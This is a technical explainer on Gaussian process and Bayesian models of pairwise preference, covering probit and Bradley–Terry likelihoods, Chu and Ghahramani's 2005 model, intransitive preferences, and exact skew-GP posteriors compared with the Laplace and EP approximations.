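# Gaussian process and Bayesian models of pairwise preference

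## Hidden utilities, comparisons and posterior distributions

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from their choices. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options, such as two room temperatures or two chatbot answers, and picks one. A Bayesian model assigns each option a latent utility, an unobserved number that represents how much the person values it. The model uses the comparisons to compute a probability distribution over these utilities instead of a single best guess. Researchers use these models to rank sports teams, to fit walking aids to their wearers and to train reward models, which are learned functions that score text or behaviour in place of a human judge.

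Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, explain why asking people for a score out of ten often works badly: different people use the scale differently, one person's scale drifts over time, and early examples anchor later scores. People are better at choosing between two items. However, a comparison carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show how strongly one item is preferred, so the model has to infer that.

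### From utilities to choice probabilities

Let f(x) be the latent utility of option x. A person who never made mistakes would pick v over u exactly when f(v) > f(u). *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives the conditions under which such a function exists for a finite set of options. The person must never prefer both v to u and u to v, and whenever they prefer v to u, they must also prefer v to w or w to u (or both) for any third option w. Real answers break these rules, if only because people make mistakes when two options are close, so the models add noise.

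Suppose a person choosing between v and u compares two noisy valuations, f(v) + ε₁ and f(u) + ε₂, and picks the item with the larger one. The person then chooses v whenever ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than f(v) − f(u). The distribution we choose for the errors determines the likelihood, which is the probability of an answer given the utilities.

With independent normal errors of variance σ², the difference of the errors is normal with variance 2σ². This gives the probit likelihood, in which Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal:

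P(v beats u) = Φ( (f(v) − f(u)) / (√2 σ) )

The other common choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). Write a = exp f(v) and b = exp f(u). The noisy valuation of u falls below x with probability exp(−b·exp(−x)). Averaging this over the possible valuations x of v, with the substitution t = exp(−x), leaves the integral of a·exp(−(a + b)t) from zero to infinity, which equals a/(a + b). That is the Bradley–Terry likelihood:

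P(v beats u) = exp f(v) / (exp f(v) + exp f(u)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(v) − f(u))))

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the noisy-valuation idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927 and the second formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered that formula independently in 1952. The paper also describes a psychological explanation from 1967 that can lead to either formula. A sensation's error is roughly normal if the sensation is the average of many small stimuli, and often Gumbel if it is the largest of them.

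Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted Bradley–Terry and probit models are usually very similar in practice. They differ more when the options are far apart. If a person picks v over u three times in four, and w over v three times in four, the odds multiply under Bradley–Terry, so w beats u at nine to one, a probability of 0.90. The probit gives 0.91. Two more steps of the same size raise the probabilities to 0.988 and 0.997 respectively. An upset between options this distant is therefore about three and a half times rarer under the probit, so one careless answer there will shift the probit estimates more.

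### Bayes' rule on one comparison

A prior is a probability distribution over the utilities before any answers arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the observed answer, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior.

Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial uses the example of a model learning the favourite home temperature of an invented person, Alice. A simplified version has only two hypotheses: Alice values 20 °C above 18 °C by one unit of utility, or the reverse. If √2σ is 1, she chooses the option she values more with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. Alice then picks 20 °C.

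| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the answer | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C better by 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 18 °C better by 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

A second identical answer would raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.84 to 0.97. A contradictory answer would instead return it to 0.50, which the model can accommodate because the likelihood allows for mistakes. The result also depends on the prior. If the first hypothesis had started at 0.20, a single answer in its favour would have raised it only to 0.57.

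Real models do the same calculation over a continuum of hypotheses. With a normal prior and either likelihood, the posterior is not normal, so most software approximates it.

### Response noise and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Response noise is randomness in the answers, which would remain even if the utilities were known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the utilities, which more data can reduce.

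If Alice has compared 19 °C with 20 °C about 160 times and picked each half the time, the posterior for the utility difference centres on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. For two ventilation settings she has never tried, the difference also centres on zero, but with a standard deviation of 2. The predicted chance of each answer is 0.50 for both pairs. After Alice answers one more question about each pair, the predicted chance that she would give the same answer again rises to 0.503 for the temperatures and 0.80 for the ventilation settings.

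*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) quantifies this distinction. It measures the epistemic part of the uncertainty as the entropy of the predicted answer (its unpredictability, at most one bit for a choice between two) minus the average entropy that would remain if the utilities were known. The paper's approximation gives about 0.005 bits for the evenly matched pair and 0.54 bits for the unfamiliar one, which is why methods for choosing questions favour the unfamiliar pair.

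The meaning of the noise term depends on who answers. *Gibbs Sampling with People*, a 2020 paper on collecting human judgements, lists sensory and cognitive noise within one person, as well as differences between people. If a model fits a single utility function to answers from a crowd, its noise term also includes genuine disagreement between people.

Researchers can look for within-person variation directly by repeating questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney, in 60 scenarios per session for up to ten sessions. Each of the two studies repeated six scenarios across sessions, three chosen to be easy and three to be controversial. When a participant answers a repeated question differently, the options cannot be the cause because they are the same. The participant may have changed their mind or made a slip,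 and the basic models treat both as noise.

The noise can also vary between questions. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), a study of vibration feedback, asks users to rate their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5 and gives low-confidence answers a larger noise variance, so those answers affect the estimated utilities less.

A posterior measures uncertainty given the model, so a wrong assumption about noise can make it both narrow and wrong. The usual likelihood treats the errors in separate comparisons as independent. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a case where they are not, drawing one error for each temperature and keeping it through all 80 comparisons. The standard probit model fitted the errors as though they were part of Alice's taste, and its error bars were too narrow. A model that included the shared errors recovered the utility much better.

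### The arbitrary zero and scale

Both likelihoods depend on the utilities only through the difference f(v) − f(u), so adding 100 to every utility changes no predicted answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that shifting all rewards equally also leaves the likelihood unchanged in the reward models behind chatbots, so a reward of 3.2 can't be interpreted by itself.

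In a Bayesian model, the prior sets the zero point of the utility scale, usually by giving every utility a prior mean of zero. If the utilities of two options have independent priors with variance 1, comparisons between the options provide information about the difference between the utilities but not about their sum, so even unlimited data cannot reduce the variance of either utility below 0.5. The posterior for the difference is therefore the one to use for judging how certain a preference is.

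The scale is arbitrary for a related reason. If Alice never erred, any increasing transformation of her utilities would produce the same answers, so only their order would matter. With noise, the size of a difference also matters, because it affects how reliably she picks the better option. But the probit likelihood depends only on the ratio of the difference to σ, so doubling every utility and σ together leaves it unchanged. Modellers therefore fix the noise level by convention. Houlsby and colleagues set √2σ to 1, and *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) sets σ to 1 on the ground that the scale of f can absorb it.

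These conventions affect how to compare numbers across papers. In the probit formula above, a utility difference of 1 means a choice probability of 0.84 if √2σ = 1 and 0.76 if σ = 1. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it means 0.73. Once the noise is fixed, the data can inform the overall spread of the utilities. A larger spread means that the person chooses more consistently.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

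So far, each option's utility could be unrelated to the others'. That is a reasonable starting assumption for baseball teams, but for temperatures it wastes information, because someone who likes 19 °C probably does not hate 18 °C.

A Gaussian process (GP) builds this in. It is a prior over whole functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The kernel, k(x, x′), sets the covariance between the utilities of options x and x′. A popular kernel is the squared exponential:

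k(x, x′) = s² exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

Here s² is the prior variance of each utility, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With s² = 1 and ℓ = 1.5 °C, the values Benavoli and Azzimonti use for Alice in their first example, three temperatures have this covariance matrix:

| | 18 °C | 19 °C | 22 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **18 °C** | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| **19 °C** | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
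| **22 °C** | 0.03 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The utilities of 18 °C and 19 °C are strongly correlated, while that of 22 °C is nearly independent of both. Suppose Alice says that she prefers 19 °C to 22 °C. With √2σ = 1, the predicted chance that she would repeat this answer rises from 0.50 to 0.72. The predicted chance that she prefers 18 °C to 22 °C also rises, to 0.70, although she has said nothing about 18 °C. For a distant pair, such as 12 °C and 14 °C, the chance that she prefers one to the other stays at 0.50.

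The mechanism is a covariance between differences. Houlsby and colleagues show that a GP prior on f induces another GP on pairs, with this covariance between f(v) − f(u) and f(v′) − f(u′):

k(v, v′) + k(u, u′) − k(v, u′) − k(u, v′)

For the two pairs in the example, it is about 1.6, which is large relative to the variances of the two differences, 1.7 and 1.9.

All of this generalisation comes from the kernel, which is an assumption. Alice's true utility has three peaks, one each for exercise, work and rest, and a length scale of ten degrees would smooth them into one. Modellers commonly pick the length scale that makes the observed answers most probable on average over the prior. This helps, but a handful of comparisons may provide little information about the length scale.

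### Where a point estimate falls short

The simplest alternative to a posterior is maximum likelihood, which keeps only the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. This is often adequate when comparisons are plentiful and well spread.

Maximum-likelihood estimation can fail when there are few comparisons. An option that has won all its comparisons gets an infinite utility, because raising it further always improves the fit. The condition that rules this out, given by Hamilton and colleagues, is that however the options are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Small datasets often violate it. A prior keeps the estimates finite, but a point estimate from the posterior still doesn't show how uncertain the utilities are. Benavoli and Azzimonti gave their model 19 error-free answers about Alice's preferences among 16 temperatures, out of 120 possible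 pairs, and none of the 19 involved 18 °C. The posterior for the difference in utility, f(20) − f(18), lay on both sides of zero. With 40 answers, still without a direct comparison of those two temperatures, the probability that Alice prefers 20 °C was close to 1. A point estimate would have ranked one temperature above the other in both cases, without showing that the first ranking was much less certain.

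The first of those situations calls for another question, and a model can detect it only if it tracks its uncertainty. As the ventilation example showed, an answer may be much more informative for one pair than for another with the same estimated difference. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for language-model rewards, notes that most reward models still output a single score per response and so leave out the epistemic uncertainty that comes from limited feedback.

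The other reason to keep the whole distribution is to avoid serious mistakes. Suppose a heating controller may replace Alice's current setting with one of two others. Setting A has an estimated advantage of 1.0 over the current setting, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and setting B has an estimated advantage of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 2. B has the higher point estimate, but if both posteriors are normal, it has a 27 per cent chance of being worse than the current setting, while A's chance is less than one in a million. Trying B is harmless for a thermostat and might be instructive, but an option like A is probably the better choice for a medical device or a robot near people.

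## The Gaussian process preference model of Chu and Ghahramani (2005)

In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) were the first to combine a Gaussian process prior with a probit likelihood in a model of preferences. Most methods at the time turned each comparison into training examples for a classifier. Chu and Ghahramani instead gave every option a latent utility and inferred all the utilities jointly, which also yields a probability for each prediction.

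The model is still a common default. *LILO* (2025) uses it to model pairwise comparisons derived from a person's written feedback, and *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses it to match users with language models. BoTorch, Meta's open-source library for Bayesian optimization, includes an implementation based on the 2005 paper.

### The prior and the likelihood

Suppose the data contain n distinct options and m comparisons, and in comparison k a person preferred option vₖ to option uₖ. The vector f contains the n unknown utilities. Under the Gaussian process prior, f is normal with mean zero and an n × n covariance matrix Σ, whose entries come from the kernel. Chu and Ghahramani use the squared exponential kernel with a prior variance of 1 and write it as exp(−κ|x − x′|²/2), so κ = 1/ℓ², where ℓ is the length scale.

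The likelihood is the probit formula, with an error variance of σ² for each option:

P(vₖ beats uₖ) = Φ(zₖ), with zₖ = (f(vₖ) − f(uₖ)) / (√2 σ)

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these m terms.

### Finding the most probable utilities

The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Its negative logarithm, apart from a constant, is

S(f) = −Σₖ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f

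where Σₖ means a sum over comparisons and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The sum is small when the utilities agree with the answers. The other term is small when the utilities are plausible under the prior, so it penalises extreme values and large differences between similar options. The minimum of S is the posterior's mode, the single most probable set of utilities.

Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, which means that it has no false minima for an algorithm to get stuck in. The proof looks at the curvature. Let φ be the standard normal density and r(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z), and let Λ be the matrix of second derivatives of the likelihood part of S. For any vector y,

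yᵀ Λ y = Σₖ λₖ (y(vₖ) − y(uₖ))², with λₖ = r(zₖ)(zₖ + r(zₖ)) / (2σ²)

Every λₖ is positive, so this sum of squares can't be negative. The prior adds the curvature Σ⁻¹, which can't be negative either. Newton's method can then find the minimum by repeatedly moving to the bottom of the parabola that matches the local slope and curvature.

The slope is zero at the mode, which gives f = Σβ. The vector β has one entry per option. Each comparison the option won adds r(zₖ)/(√2σ) to its entry, and each one it lost subtracts the same amount. The more surprising the answer, the larger r is. It is about 0.06 for a win that the utilities made very likely (z = 2) and 2.37 for an equally large upset (z = −2), so upsets have far more influence on the estimates.

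### The Laplace approximation

The exact posterior isn't normal, because the Φ terms make it lopsided. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the mode. To get the spread, Chu and Ghahramani expand S around the mode and keep terms up to second order. The slope vanishes there, so what remains is a constant plus a quadratic, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a normal density. Its covariance matrix is

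(Σ⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹

with Λ evaluated at the mode. In other words, the precision (the inverse of the covariance) is the prior precision plus whatever the comparisons add. With √2σ = 1, a comparison adds λ = 0.64 if the fitted utilities are equal, but only 0.11 if they already favoured the winner by two units. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still uses this approximation and extends it to the slope and curvature of the utility function.

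### One comparison, worked through

Suppose options u and v have independent N(0, 1) priors, √2σ = 1, and v beats u once. Then f = Σβ gives f(v) = r(d) and f(u) = −r(d), where d = f(v) − f(u), so d = 2r(d). Starting from d = 0, Newton's method moves to 0.702 and then converges to 0.765. At the mode, f(v) is therefore about 0.38 and f(u) about −0.38.

The prior variance of the difference was 2, so its prior precision was 0.5. The comparison adds λ = 0.383 × (0.765 + 0.383) = 0.44 to the precision. The new precision is 0.94, so the new variance is 1/0.94 = 1.06.

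To predict a new comparison between options a and b, the model needs their posterior means and the posterior variance of their difference, s². The prediction is

P(a beats b) = Φ( (mean of f(a) − mean of f(b)) / √(2σ² + s²) )

The term 2σ² is response noise and s² is epistemic uncertainty, and both move the predicted probability closer to one half. For a second contest between v and u, this gives Φ(0.765/√2.06) = 0.70, compared with 0.73 under the exact posterior.

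Another option, w, has not been compared with anything. Its prior covariance is 0.8 with v and 0 with u. The posterior mean for an uncompared option is the sum of the β values, each weighted by the option's prior covariance with the corresponding compared option. For w this is 0.8 × 0.38 + 0 × (−0.38) ≈ 0.31. The variance of f(w) falls from 1 to 0.85.

| Pair | Mean difference | Variance before | Variance after | Chance that the first wins |
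|---|---|---|---|---|
| v against u | 0.77 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| w against u | 0.69 | 2.00 | 1.24 | 0.68 |
| v against w | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The single answer was almost as informative about w against u as about the pair the person judged. It gave almost no information about v against w, because the kernel had already made those two utilities nearly equal.

The formula for the predictive variance in the 2005 paper contains Λ⁻¹, which does not exist. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the likelihood has zero curvature in that direction and Λ cannot be inverted. BoTorch computes the same quantity without the inverse by solving a linear system with the matrix ΛΣ + I, where I is the identity matrix.

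### Setting the kernel and the noise

The calculation so far took κ and σ as given. To choose them, Chu and Ghahramani maximize the evidence, which is the probability of the observed answers averaged over all utilities that the prior allows. The Laplace approximation gives it in closed form:

evidence ≈ exp(−S(f at the mode)) × |I + ΣΛ|^(−1/2)

The exponential factor is high when some plausible set of utilities explains the answers well. The determinant factor compares the volume of the posterior with that of the prior and penalises settings under which only a narrow range of utilities would fit. The gradient of the log evidence has a formula, so a standard gradient method can search for the best settings.

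In the example above, the approximate evidence is 0.49. The exact value is 0.50, and it would be 0.50 for any kernel and any noise level, because a prior with mean zero favours neither option. A single comparison therefore contains no information about κ or σ, which have to come from the pattern across several answers. Suppose w is now compared with u. The exact evidence for both answers together, under two possible covariances between v and w, is:

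| Second answer | Covariance 0.8 | Covariance 0 |
|---|---|---|
| w beats u | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| u beats w | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The evidence is higher for a kernel that strongly correlates the values of the similar options v and w if both beat u, and for one that correlates them weakly if only one does. With only two answers, though, the difference is small.

Because only the best values of κ and σ are kept, the posterior over utilities also leaves out uncertainty about them. Chu and Ghahramani acknowledge that a full Bayesian treatment would average over these values, but they avoided it because of the computation required. The evidence, unlike S, may have several peaks, so they recommend trying more than one starting point.

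The scale of the utilities is arbitrary, so the 2005 model fixes the prior variance at 1 and learns σ, while BoTorch fixes σ at 1 and learns the prior variance.

### Tests against a support vector machine

Chu and Ghahramani compared their model with constraint classification, a 2002 method that turns each comparison into a positive and a negative example. They implemented constraint classification with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. They tested both methods on five datasets from regression problems, in which the task is to predict a number such as a house price. In each pair, the option with the higher number counted as preferred. They drew 100 to 1,000 training pairs and 20,000 test pairs, and repeated this 20 times.

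| Dataset | Training pairs | Features | Support vector machine, error % | Gaussian process, error % | One length scale per feature, error % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 16.01 | 14.43 | 16.56 |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 20.37 | 17.78 | 18.26 |
| MachineCpu | 500 | 6 | 15.31 | 12.12 | 12.86 |
| BostonHouse | 700 | 13 | 13.30 | 12.85 | 10.44 |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 18.76 | 17.29 | 17.35 |

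The Gaussian process had the lower average error on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on Triazines, MachineCpu and Abalone. The last column shows a variant that gives each feature its own length scale, so that the model can learn to ignore irrelevant features. This variant did considerably better than the single length scale on the housing data but worse on Pyrimidines, perhaps because 100 pairs are too few to set 27 length scales.

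These results are good evidence that the method predicts well when a single utility exists, but weaker evidence about people, because a computer derived every answer from a stored number and so the answers contained no slips or contradictions. Chu and Ghahramani also measured only how often the model picked the right winner. This doesn't test whether outcomes predicted with probability 0.70 occur 70 per cent of the time, and most uses of the posterior depend on that.

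### Why extra comparisons are cheap

The slowest step is computing the determinant of an n × n matrix, where n is the number of distinct options. This takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the number of options makes it about eight times slower. Each comparison involves only two options, so it changes two entries of β and four entries of Λ and leaves the matrices the same size. Doubling the number of comparisons among the same options therefore adds little time.

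Chu and Ghahramani checked this on 201 medical references that experts had graded as definitely, possibly or not relevant to a query. They trained the Gaussian process and the support vector machine on 100 to 1,000 pairs, and the two were about equally accurate. Over that range, the time for one fit of the support vector machine increased about 160-fold, growing roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.2, while the time for one fit of the Gaussian process stayed nearly flat.

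The advantage depends on reusing options. If every question shows two new ones, n is twice the number of comparisons, so computation time grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. If the model is also used to choose the questions, it must be refitted after each answer. The 2005 paper suggested choosing questions by expected information gain but left that to future work. Ryzhov (2026), in *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*, avoids the refitting with a formula that updates the mean and covariance after each answer. The update is fast, but errors can build up because it treats the previous approximation as if it were an exact prior.

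### Ranking labels

The 2005 paper also covers a related problem in which preferences over a fixed set of labels depend on context. Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate it with Alice's ranking of brownies, fruit cake and ice cream, which changes with the day of the year. The model gives each label its own Gaussian process, so each dessert has a utility curve over the year. It handles Alice's preference for fruit cake over brownies on day 90 with the same probit formula, applied to the two curves' values on that day. The model predicts a ranking by sorting the labels by their posterior means.

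Ordinary classification also fits this scheme if the correct label is treated as preferred to all the others. Chu and Ghahramani compared their model with the support vector machine on five classification datasets, and it made significantly fewer errors in predicting preferences on two of them. In simulated ranking problems with 2 to 10 labels, their model was clearly better, especially when there were many labels. A drawback is that the matrices are large, with a row for every combination of an example and a label.

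### Does one utility function suffice?

The model predicts that the option with the higher posterior mean will win any pair, so its predictions always form a single ranking and cannot contain a cycle, even if the answers do.

Suppose a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A in all ten trials of each pair. Every option then has ten wins and ten losses, so with independent N(0, 1) priors and √2σ = 1, the posterior mode puts all three utilities at zero and the model predicts a probability of 0.50 for every pair. The standard deviation of each utility difference falls from 1.41 in the prior to 0.32 in the posterior. The posterior therefore puts almost all its probability on near-indifference, although the person's answers are perfectly predictable.

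Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, argue that such patterns are common and often aren't noise. Some feature of C may matter when a person compares it with A but not when they compare it with B, so the criterion changes from pair to pair. Their model drops the utility function and places a Gaussian process directly on g(v, u), the strength of preference for v over u. The covariance between g(v, u) and g(v′, u′) is

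k(v, v′) k(u, u′) − k(v, u′) k(u, v′)

The function g satisfies g(v, u) = −g(u, v), so the two choice probabilities sum to one. This symmetry is the only constraint on g. Chau and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently flexible kernel k, functions of this kind can approximate any bounded, continuous g that has this symmetry and tends to zero at infinity.

If A, B and C are unrelated, this covariance makes the three pairs independent. With a probit likelihood, the pair model then predicts each answer in the cycle with probability 11/12, or 0.92. But if the only data are one win of A over B and one of B over C, the 2005 model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.75, whereas the pair model stays at 0.50 because it does not assume that preferences are transitive. The pair model can also take a lot of computation. The 201 medical references form 20,100 possible pairs, and in the worst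 case its matrix needs a row for each, although most real datasets cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

Chau and colleagues tested both models on four real datasets, training on 70 per cent of the comparisons and predicting the rest, over 20 random splits. They also included logistic regression, a linear model, trained on both orderings of each pair.

| Data | Options | 2005 model, accuracy % | Gaussian process on pairs, accuracy % | Logistic regression, accuracy % |
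|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon contests | 35 | 51 | 78 | 71 |
| Flat lizard contests | 77 | 80 | 83 | 77 |
| American football games | 32 | 51 | 59 | 65 |
| Citations between papers | 1,025 | 66 | 74 | 62 |

The pair model outperformed the 2005 model on all four datasets, and the difference was significant on all but the lizard data. Chau and colleagues take this as evidence that real preference data rarely fit a single ranking.

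The last column weakens that conclusion. A logistic regression trained on both orderings scores each option by a weighted sum of its features. That score is a utility function, so this model also implies a single ranking. Yet it reached 71 per cent on the chameleons and was the best method on the football games. Cycles therefore can't be the main reason the 2005 model did no better than chance on those two datasets, and a poorly fitting kernel or length scale seems at least as likely. It also matters that the data are fights, football games and citations rather than a person's preferences.

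In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) repeated one of the simulations from the 2020 paper. When a single utility generated the answers, the 2005 model beat the pair model. Chau and colleagues had seen that advantage only when comparisons were sparse. When several criteria conflicted, a third method performed best. It learns several utilities and lets the person reply that neither option is better.

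The same authors also built comparisons from five engineering and environmental datasets with three criteria each. When a two-out-of-three majority settled conflicts between the criteria, the 2005 model was more accurate than the pair model on two datasets, less accurate on two and equally accurate on one. The model with several utilities scored higher than both on four of the five, but its training data also marked which pairs were in conflict, information the other models did not receive.

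Dropping the assumption of consistency can also make predictions less accurate when people are in fact consistent. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated Alice's comfort as a function of temperature and humidity and trained on 130 comparisons. A Gaussian process with a built-in utility function predicted 95 per cent of new answers correctly, against 86 per cent for an ordinary Gaussian process classifier on pairs and 85 per cent for a small neural network. They argue that modelling why someone's answers look inconsistent is usually more accurate and more informative than assuming that the person has no underlying utilities. This seems right for one person judging by one criterion. The case for the pair model is stronger when repeated questions keep producing the same cycle, since independent slips would rarely do that.

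### When comparisons share their errors

Chu and Ghahramani derive the likelihood by adding an error to each option's utility, but multiplying the likelihood terms implies that the errors are drawn afresh for each comparison. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that these assumptions differ when an option appears in more than one comparison.

Suppose v and two other options have equal utilities. If the errors are fresh in each comparison, v beats both of the others with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. If each option has one error that persists across comparisons, v beats both whenever its error is the largest of the three, which has probability ⅓. A win over one rival then raises the chance of beating the other from ½ to ⅔, although v is no better than either. The standard model can explain such runs of wins only by raising the utility of v, which is why it went wrong in the simulation of Alice's persistent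 errors.

Persistent errors arise when someone evaluates each option once and the comparisons come from those evaluations. In the 2005 scaling test, for example, experts graded each medical reference, so a single wrong grade affects every pair that contains that reference. The same happens when software splits a person's ranking of five items into ten comparisons. Recent work often keeps the simpler assumption. *DT-PBO* (2025), for example, keeps it but replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree.

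Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial fixes this by treating the errors as additional unknowns. Each option gets an error e with variance σ², and a preference for v over u means that f(v) + e(v) is greater than f(u) + e(u), with no other randomness. The posterior is then a normal distribution truncated to the region where all these inequalities hold, and they draw samples from it. If no option appears in more than one comparison, the result is the same as under the standard model.

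However, this version cannot accommodate inconsistent answers, because every option has a single noisy valuation once the errors are fixed. If Alice prefers 19 °C to 20 °C on Monday and reverses herself on Tuesday, no set of errors can satisfy both inequalities and the posterior does not exist. A model for data with repeated questions and occasional reversals needs both a persistent error for each option and a fresh one for each answer.

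## Computing the posterior: skew Gaussian processes against faster approximations

The Laplace approximation replaces a skewed posterior with a symmetric bell curve, and for more than fifteen years most work on Gaussian process preference models used it or something similar. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2021) proves that the true posterior is a skew Gaussian process and that a computer can draw samples from it. Researchers can therefore measure the approximations' errors, which are small when people answer inconsistently and large when they answer reliably.

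### The exact posterior

Write the m comparisons as a matrix W, with a row for each comparison and a column for each option. Row k has 1/(√2σ) in the winner's column, −1/(√2σ) in the loser's column and zeros elsewhere, so entry k of Wf is the scaled utility difference zₖ from the 2005 model. The likelihood of the whole dataset is then

P(data given f) = Φ(z₁) × … × Φ(zₘ) = Φ_m(Wf)

where Φ_m(a) is the probability that m independent standard normal variables all fall below the corresponding entries of a. With a normal prior of mean zero and covariance Σ, the posterior density is

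p(f given data) = φ(f; 0, Σ) × Φ_m(Wf) / Φ_m(0; Γ), with Γ = WΣWᵀ + I

Here φ(f; 0, Σ) is the prior density, and Φ_m(0; Γ) is the probability that m normal variables with covariance Γ are all below zero. This denominator is the exact evidence, which Chu and Ghahramani had to approximate. The distribution is a unified skew-normal. Benavoli and colleagues show that the utilities of any further options follow the same kind of distribution, so the posterior over the whole function is a skew Gaussian process.

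The result is easier to see through the noisy margins. Let y = Wf + e, where e contains m independent standard normal errors. Entry k of y is the amount by which the winner's noisy valuation exceeded the loser's in comparison k, divided by √2σ. Before anyone answers, f and y are jointly normal. The answers reveal only that every entry of y is positive, so the posterior is a normal distribution conditioned on some of its variables being positive. If the margins themselves were known, f would again be exactly normal. This gives a recipe for drawing a posterior sample:

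1. Draw y from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Γ, truncated so that every entry is positive.
2. Draw r from an ordinary normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ − ΣWᵀΓ⁻¹WΣ.
3. Set f = ΣWᵀΓ⁻¹y + r.

All the skew comes from the truncated draw. The same draws of y can be reused for any new option, which saves time when a search has to score thousands of candidates.

The posterior is exact only for given kernel settings. Choosing those settings requires the evidence, an m-dimensional probability that takes a lot of computation when m is large. Benavoli and colleagues therefore split the answers into batches of 30 and maximise a lower bound on the evidence, which is the sum of the batch probabilities, minus the number of batches, plus one. Under a prior with mean zero, no batch can have a probability above one half, so with two or more batches the bound is never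 positive and is therefore uninformative. Maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of the batch probabilities, which may still lead to sensible settings but isn't guaranteed to.

The matrix W can also hold other kinds of answer. In manufacturing, some machine settings produce nothing to compare. For each setting, Benavoli and colleagues add a row to W with a single non-zero entry that records whether the setting worked, and the posterior remains a skew Gaussian process. On a two-input test problem with forbidden zones, their method found good settings faster than the usual method of subtracting a large penalty from the objective.

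### The one-comparison example again

In the earlier example, options u and v have independent N(0, 1) priors, √2σ = 1, and v beats u once. Then W = (−1, 1), with u's column first, and Γ = 2 + 1 = 3. The margin y is drawn from the positive half of N(0, 3). The recipe gives the utility difference d = f(v) − f(u) as 2y/3 + r, where r has variance 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. For example, drawing y = 1.5 and r = −0.3 gives d = 0.7.

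The mean of y is √(6/π) = 1.38, so the exact posterior mean of d is 0.92. The exact variance is (4/9) × 3 × (1 − 2/π) + 2/3 = 1.15. The Laplace approximation gave a mean of 0.77 and a variance of 1.06 because it is centered on the mode, which differs from the mean in a lopsided distribution.

Expectation propagation (EP) is the other widely used normal approximation. It replaces each Φ term of the likelihood with a bell-shaped term. To update one of these terms, EP removes it from the current approximation, puts the exact Φ term in its place, computes the resulting mean and variance, and picks the bell-shaped term that reproduces them. It cycles through the comparisons until the terms stop changing. With a single comparison, one update gives the exact posterior mean and variance.

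| Method | Mean of d | Variance of d | Chance that v wins again | Chance that v is really worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.732 | 0.196 |
| EP | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.735 | 0.195 |
| Laplace | 0.77 | 1.06 | 0.703 | 0.229 |

At this noise level, EP is almost perfect and the Laplace approximation is tolerable. The posterior is only mildly lopsided, with a skewness of 0.27 (any symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero).

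### When the noise goes to zero

Now suppose the person makes fewer and fewer mistakes while the prior stays the same. The table gives the probability that v is the worse option even though it beat u once. To make the noise levels easier to interpret, the second column shows the exact chance that the person would repeat the answer.

| √2σ | Chance of the same answer again | Exact, v worse | EP, v worse | Laplace, v worse |
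|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 19.6% | 19.5% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 2.2% | 9.4% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 9.3% | 46% |
| Limit at 0 | 100% | 0% | 9.3% | 50% |

The Laplace column moves in the wrong direction. The more reliable the person is, the less their answer changes the approximate probability that the chosen option is better, until that probability is about 50% even though the option is certain to be better.

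With no noise, the answer proves that d is positive. The exact posterior is the prior with its negative half cut off, and it peaks at the cut, where d = 0. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on that peak, so it places half of its probability on negative values of d, which are impossible.

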